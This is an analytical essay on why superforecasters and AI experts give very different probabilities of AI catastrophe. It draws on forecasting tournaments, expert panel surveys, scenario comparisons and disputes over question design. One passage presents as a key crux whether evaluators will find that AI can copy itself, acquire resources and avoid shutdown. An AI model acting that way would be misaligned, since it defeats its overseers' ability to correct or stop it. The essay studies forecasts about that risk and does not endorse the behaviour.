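Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining gap to differences in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought a sudden end to humanity was unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to other species, especially large mammals, when more intelligent humans arrived. They also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

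Equally uncertain people can reach very different probabilities from these starting points. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose there are five independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met. The chance that all five are met is about 33%. Extinction therefore has a 33% chance if it requires all five, but a 67% chance if survival requires all five. This difference can arise without either side being more frightened than the other. The sceptics' otherwise good summaries of the other side's case left out the argument that survival needs many things to go right, so they may have understood its individual points better than its overall argument.

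Some forum readers doubted this explanation. One argued that a general trust in long arguments should show up in other debates too. If the concerned group trusts them only about AI, that looks more like special pleading for a favourite idea than a worldview. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because there are no past examples to use. The project covered only AI, so it can't show whether the group trusts long arguments on other subjects. "Worldview" may also be just a label for the disagreement, which would leave its cause unexplained.

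If the disagreement is this deep, near-term events shouldn't do much to resolve it, and participants didn't expect them to. They looked for *cruxes*, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates of the long-run risk. For each candidate, they estimated the probability of a yes and the probability of existential catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers then calculated how far apart a typical pair of opponents would be, on average, after learning the answer. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By their calculation, knowing the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

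This follows largely from how low the sceptics' estimates were, rather than from stubbornness. A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the sceptics gave METR's finding only about a 1% chance, but would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if it happened.

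The concerned group also responded to events. Its median fell from 25% to 20% during the project, and three of the six people who lowered their estimates cited growing government and public attention to AI risk. One of them went from 60% to 30%. The severity of extinction did not change between April and June, so these people's estimates depended at least partly on what they thought would happen, though dread could still have inflated both the earlier and the later figures.

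### Agreement over a thousand years

The project's most surprising result came from questions about longer periods and other kinds of harm. The table gives each group's median. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which is narrower than the tournament's definition of catastrophe.

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
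| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

The very bad outcomes in the last row were extinction, a 50% fall in population, and a collapse in life satisfaction to below 4 on a 10-point scale. The near-disappearance of the gap in that row is a discovery, but the size of the first gap is not, because the institute had chosen the participants because they disagreed.

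The concerned group and the sceptics seem to differ mainly about when AI will do great harm and whether that harm will include the end of humanity. For the next thousand years, the sceptics also gave a very high probability of great harm from AI. This doesn't fit a simple severity account, in which the concerned group gives higher numbers because disaster troubles them more. A disaster is just as terrible in 2500 as in 2090, so on that account the groups should have disagreed about the next thousand years as well.

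How strongly this counts against severity depends on whether dread multiplies the odds of a terrible AI outcome (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) or adds a fixed amount to its probability. The concerned group's odds of existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 208 times the sceptics'. If dread multiplied the odds of any terrible AI outcome by that much, someone with the sceptics' evidence and the concerned group's dread would have put the thousand-year risk at 99%, far above the concerned group's median of 40%. If dread added 20 percentage points instead, the same person would have said 50%, which is much closer. But dread would then have to add 20 points to a risk of about 0.1%, and it added only about three points in most of the experiments where psychologists found an effect.

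The agreement has weaknesses as evidence. The thousand-year question both extended the period and broadened the harm, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. It also presented the bad outcomes as separate possibilities, and splitting an outcome into several options tends to raise the total probability people give it. The sceptics' figure had further to rise, so this could have lifted it more than the concerned group's. Many participants in both groups doubted that anyone could forecast so far ahead, and the figures of 30% and 40% may partly reflect how people answer when they have no idea.

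Severity could still explain the gap, because people may dread a catastrophe in their own or their children's lifetime much more than one in the year 2700. That dread would raise their estimates for this century but not for the distant future, which would produce roughly this pattern. To test this, researchers would need to ask about a harmless event with the same two deadlines and see whether the concerned group again expected it much sooner.

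The sceptics did care about the stakes. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance.

### Looking for confirmation

Karger and colleagues think that participants looked mainly for evidence that fitted their existing views, which would help explain why neither group persuaded the other. As signs of this, they note that the strongest proponents of AI risk gave extreme forecasts only for distant dates and overestimated other people's forecasts.

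Such one-sided searching changes a person's evidence, so it is not a severity effect. Any prior commitment can cause it. A space travel enthusiast could collect reasons to expect a colony on Mars, and a sceptic of AI risk could collect reasons not to worry.

The severity of the outcome might still motivate people to believe in it, either through fear or through the sense of importance that the belief gives them. A forum critic of the adversarial collaboration suggested the second motive, arguing that if people who work on AI safety are right, they are among the most important people in history, and that stories of doom and salvation have long given believers a sense of purpose.

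The contrast between near and distant forecasts is weaker evidence of one-sided searching than it first appears. Anyone who thinks the danger lies with future systems will give higher probabilities for later dates, even if they have weighed the evidence fairly. For example, someone who expects AI to overtake humans in about 2045 should give a modest probability for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

The overestimates of other people's forecasts are more informative, because they suggest that the proponents believed their own numbers. Someone who privately thinks 5% but reports 15% to be on the safe side knows that 15% is too high, and has no particular reason to expect high forecasts from others unless they assume that everyone else is also rounding up. Someone who believes 15% and finds the reasons compelling will expect others to find them compelling too. So if severity raised the proponents'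 estimates, it probably did so by changing what they believed and not just what they reported.

Social influence could keep both groups from changing their estimates. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the questions whose answers would most change each side's estimate was whether its own peers would change theirs. That may be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence.

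### Staying close to the base rate

The superforecasters' numbers may be too low, though people usually try to explain the gap by asking why the experts' numbers were so high. Superforecasters learn to start from how often something has happened before and to adjust cautiously, which works very well over short periods. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on the tournament's resolved questions, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

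The same habit does badly when something changes abruptly. Humans have never gone extinct, and they have never built an AI system more capable than people in every respect, so a forecaster who relies on history will start with a probability close to zero for both. According to McCluskey, many superforecasters in the tournament suspected that recent AI progress was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. That was a reasonable lesson from the previous decades, and it led them to give AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025.

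The forum critic thought that the sceptics had less reason to be biased than the concerned group, since they would have lost little by going from 0.1% to 2%. But superforecasters may have more at stake than the critic assumed. People whose reputation depends on not being fooled by dramatic predictions could find it uncomfortable to endorse one as dramatic as AI catastrophe.

The superforecasters' good records can't show that such a low figure is right. If someone follows 38 unrelated dangers, each with a 3% chance of happening, there is a 31% chance that none of them happens. If each has a 0.38% chance, there is an 87% chance that none happens. A forecaster who had seen none of the 38 happen would have only modest grounds for preferring the lower figure, and most of the tournament's questions weren't even about dangers. More of them will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick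 Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will have been wrong again about the speed of AI, but they could still be right that it won't kill everyone.

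## Forecasts that hold the harm fixed and vary AI progress

Another way to test for dread is to keep the catastrophe the same and change only how fast people assume AI will advance. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it launched in June 2025 and surveys roughly every month. The panel's 339 experts come from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also surveys about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public. Panelists typically spend 44 minutes on a survey, while participants in the 2022 tournament had months. But the panel is much larger than the tournament's group of 30 AI experts, and many of its members are prominent computer scientists or economists, not specialists in existential risk.

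### The same catastrophe in two futures

In the panel's ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and for a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute published their medians for both scenarios, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the medians with no scenario assumed.

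| Experts' median for AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

If dread alone had determined the forecasts, the ratio would have been 1. It is highest for 2030, probably because the scenarios describe AI in that year, and progress that starts slowly has decades to catch up afterward. But the experts don't seem to expect the two futures to become equally safe, since their median forecast rises between 2030 and 2050 by 0.92 percentage points in the slow future and by 4 points in the rapid one.

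In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the harm would ever reach a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings and lead to protective laws first.

There is no sign in these figures that reading about superhuman machines made the experts more pessimistic in general, which should also have raised their forecasts for nuclear war and pandemics. They gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 with no scenario assumed, and 15% with rapid AI progress. Subtracting the medians for AI leaves about 5 points for all other causes in both cases. Medians don't strictly subtract like this, and some experts thought AI was becoming so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it,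 so they may have counted an AI-assisted nuclear war under AI.

The experts' forecasts of good outcomes were also higher in the rapid-progress scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers the panel's tenth wave, mentions over a million fewer deaths from disease and a ten-year increase in life expectancy. The experts seem to have treated the scenario as information about how much AI would change the world, for better or worse.

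Faster AI progress raised their forecasts for cybercrime much less than their forecasts for catastrophe. They expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, 1.5 times as much. A severity effect could explain the difference, but we should expect progress to matter more for catastrophe anyway, because AI would need new abilities to kill 800 million people, whereas criminals already took nearly $21 billion in 2025.

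Experts' forecasts vary with assumptions about safety as well as the speed of AI progress. Saeri and colleagues asked experts for the chance of catastrophic harm from 24 risks, defining catastrophic harm the same way throughout. Eighteen risks had at least a 10% chance, but when the experts were asked to assume cost-effective precautions, only five had more than a 10% chance.

### How much dread the ratios could hide

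If dread added the same number of percentage points to every estimate, the low estimates for slow progress limit how large that addition could be. The median expert's estimate for 2030 was 0.08%, so dread can't have added more than 0.08 points to it. For 2100, it could have added at most two points. Both limits are below the roughly three points that the poisonous apples added in the orchard experiments.

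If severity multiplied every estimate by the same factor, the ratio between the estimates for rapid and slow progress would not change. Asymmetric loss, where guessing too low is worse than guessing too high, could even increase it. Suppose an expert thinks the risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 1% to 3% with slow progress and anywhere from 0% to 10% with rapid progress. If errors in both directions are equally bad, the best answers are 2% and 5%, a ratio of 2.5. If guessing too low is nine times as bad, they are 2.8% and 9%, a ratio of 3.2. The estimate for rapid progress rises more because the expert is less certain about it.

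Asking each expert about both futures also encourages different answers, because someone who sees the same question twice with one fact changed can guess that the fact is supposed to matter. The institute could avoid this by randomly assigning each expert one future. The ratio might then shrink, though this effect is unlikely to explain all of a fivefold difference.

The institute's new forecasts from AI models use a similar method. In September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 0.47% chance of AI catastrophe by 2030 and 12.3% by 2100, both higher than the experts' figures. The models also predicted the top score on an index of AI capabilities six months later. When each model assumed that the score would be at the 75th percentile of its forecast, its estimate of catastrophe by 2030 rose, by a factor of 1.42 for the group. This was a much smaller change in assumptions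 than the experts were given. The models' estimates may also just reflect the human view that more capable AI is more dangerous.

### The dispute over the scenarios

People had already argued about the scenarios in November 2025, when the institute published the panel's first results. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would, at that date, say each description best matched events. Experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, on average, and the institute reported these figures as the chances of the scenarios.

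Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The share she should expect is:

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

The institute scores these answers by their squared error, and under that rule her best answer is 35%, even though she believes 23%. Some panelists probably answered 23% anyway, and one superforecaster admitted misreading the question this way. As a result, nobody can tell which question a given panelist answered.

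By early December, the institute had corrected its report to describe the figures as expected shares of the panel. Its researchers defended the design by saying that people in 2030 may still disagree about how fast AI has progressed, but a vote gives the researchers something to score. Karger also argued that the error had no large effect on the results because each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

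The first critic's main complaint was about anchoring, because calling one scenario "slow" made a great deal of progress seem like the minimum. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. The critic put the chance of all this by 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. One of the report's authors replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that level. The critic's forecast has since become harder to defend. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that most people had expected too little progress, especially superforecasters and the public.

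It could still be right about anchoring, since a list can raise people's answers even if the true figure turns out to be higher than those answers. The confusion over votes matters less for the catastrophe forecasts, because there the experts assumed a scenario and did not have to predict it. But the confusion makes those forecasts harder to check for consistency, because an overall estimate should equal the weighted average of the estimates for each scenario. If 28%, 49% and 23% were the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress, the risk by 2100 with moderate progress would have to be about 4.4% to produce the overall 5%. That is plausible, since it falls between the 2% for slow progress and the 10% for rapid progress, but the weights may not be probabilities.

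The slow scenario in the ninth wave also leaves AI fairly capable. If the experts had instead considered a future in which AI stopped improving in 2025, their estimates would probably have been lower, making their estimates for rapid progress more than five times as high by comparison.

### Assuming human-level AI in 2022

The institute had tried a rougher version of this test after the 2022 tournament. It asked participants for the probability of human extinction, assuming that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. Other questions assumed *transformative AI*, which counted as having arrived once a year's world output was more than 15% above its previous peak. The first row of the table shows what these respondents had forecast in the tournament itself.

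| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI, and the experts' tripled. The pattern resembles the panel's, but the quadrupling is much weaker evidence than the panel's ratios because the question also changed. The first row concerns extinction caused by AI, while the later questions did not name a cause. This change could account for the whole rise, since the groups' estimates after assuming AGI equal the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause by 2100,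 which the Forecasting Research Institute reported as 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. The comparison is loose, because the 6% came from experts in every field and only 23 AI experts answered the later questions.

If participants did have AI in mind, doubts about progress explain only part of the superforecasters' low estimates. The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance. If they had agreed with the experts that extinction would have a 6% chance in that case, their overall estimate would have been at least 0.78% (13% of 6%), more than three times the 0.225% they gave. They must also have thought extinction less likely after AGI than the experts did.

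Extending the deadline narrowed the gap between superforecasters and experts more than assuming AGI did. Moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 tripled the superforecasters' figure but raised the experts' only from 6% to 7%. The superforecasters seem to have expected the danger to take longer to develop, as their tournament forecasts for 2050 also suggested.

### A much smaller disaster

In the ninth wave, the institute also asked about an AI-driven event that would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Forecasters most often imagined cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. This time the superforecasters gave a higher probability than the experts, and the public gave by far the lowest. The table shows their answers beside two results from the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts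 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth-wave results.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the smaller AI disaster by 2050 | 70% | 62% | 35% |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 69.8% | 57.5% | 42.0% |
| Median year for AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |

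The superforecasters had the most favourable view of AI but gave the highest chance of a disaster, while the public had the least favourable view and gave the lowest. A general fear of AI would have produced the opposite order. Expectations of progress fit this order much better, since the groups that expected AI to improve sooner also thought a disaster more likely. With only three groups, that match could be a coincidence, but the public's answers still show that people can dislike AI without giving high probabilities for the harm it might do.

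The superforecasters' 70% also shows that they don't give low numbers for every kind of harm from AI. In 2022, their median for AI catastrophe by 2050 was about a seventh of the experts'. This contrast could be evidence for the severity effect, because the experts' estimates exceed the superforecasters' only when the outcome is horrifying. But the two groups may simply agree that AI will cause accidents and disagree about whether it could kill 800 million people, which would require very different abilities from causing an accident. The two sets of forecasts also came from different people, four years apart.

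A better comparison would use the share of smaller disasters that turn into catastrophes. The panel's experts gave 62% to the smaller disaster by 2050 and 2% to catastrophe, which implies a share of about 3%. If the answers from the panel's superforecasters implied a much smaller share, severity would remain a possible reason. The institute's summary of the ninth wave gives only the experts' medians for catastrophe.

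### Was the 2022 gap about progress?

By 2026, experts and superforecasters had similar expectations of AI. In the eighth wave, both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The institute now defined AGI as AI that can outperform most professionals at non-physical work at a reasonable cost, an easier standard than replacing all human labour. Even so, the superforecasters' answers imply about a 40% chance by 2047, compared with the 13% by 2070 that superforecasters gave in 2022.

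The superforecasters also expected AI to matter about as much as the experts did. The institute used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered in both the first and eighth waves, the superforecasters' average for 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The difference between the groups fell by about half in nine months.

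Different expectations of AI progress could in principle have produced much of the 2022 gap between superforecasters and experts. Suppose every superforecaster in the tournament had expected slow progress, every expert had expected rapid progress, and both groups had otherwise agreed with today's panel. The experts' estimates of catastrophe would then have been 12.5 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and five times for both 2050 and 2100. The actual ratios were 35 for 2030, 6.8 for 2050 and 5.6 for 2100. The example comes close for 2050 and 2100 only because each group in it is certain of a different future. The real groups were less certain, so some of the gap must have had another source.

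The choice of experts is one likely source. The panel's experts gave the same kind of catastrophe by 2100 a 5% chance, compared with 12% from the tournament's AI experts and 2.13% from the superforecasters. The severity of the outcome hadn't changed, and AI's rapid progress in the meantime should have raised the estimate. The panel's experts also differed little from its superforecasters on most questions from the beginning. Their agreement in 2026 may therefore be weak evidence about the tournament's experts, who might still be far from both groups.
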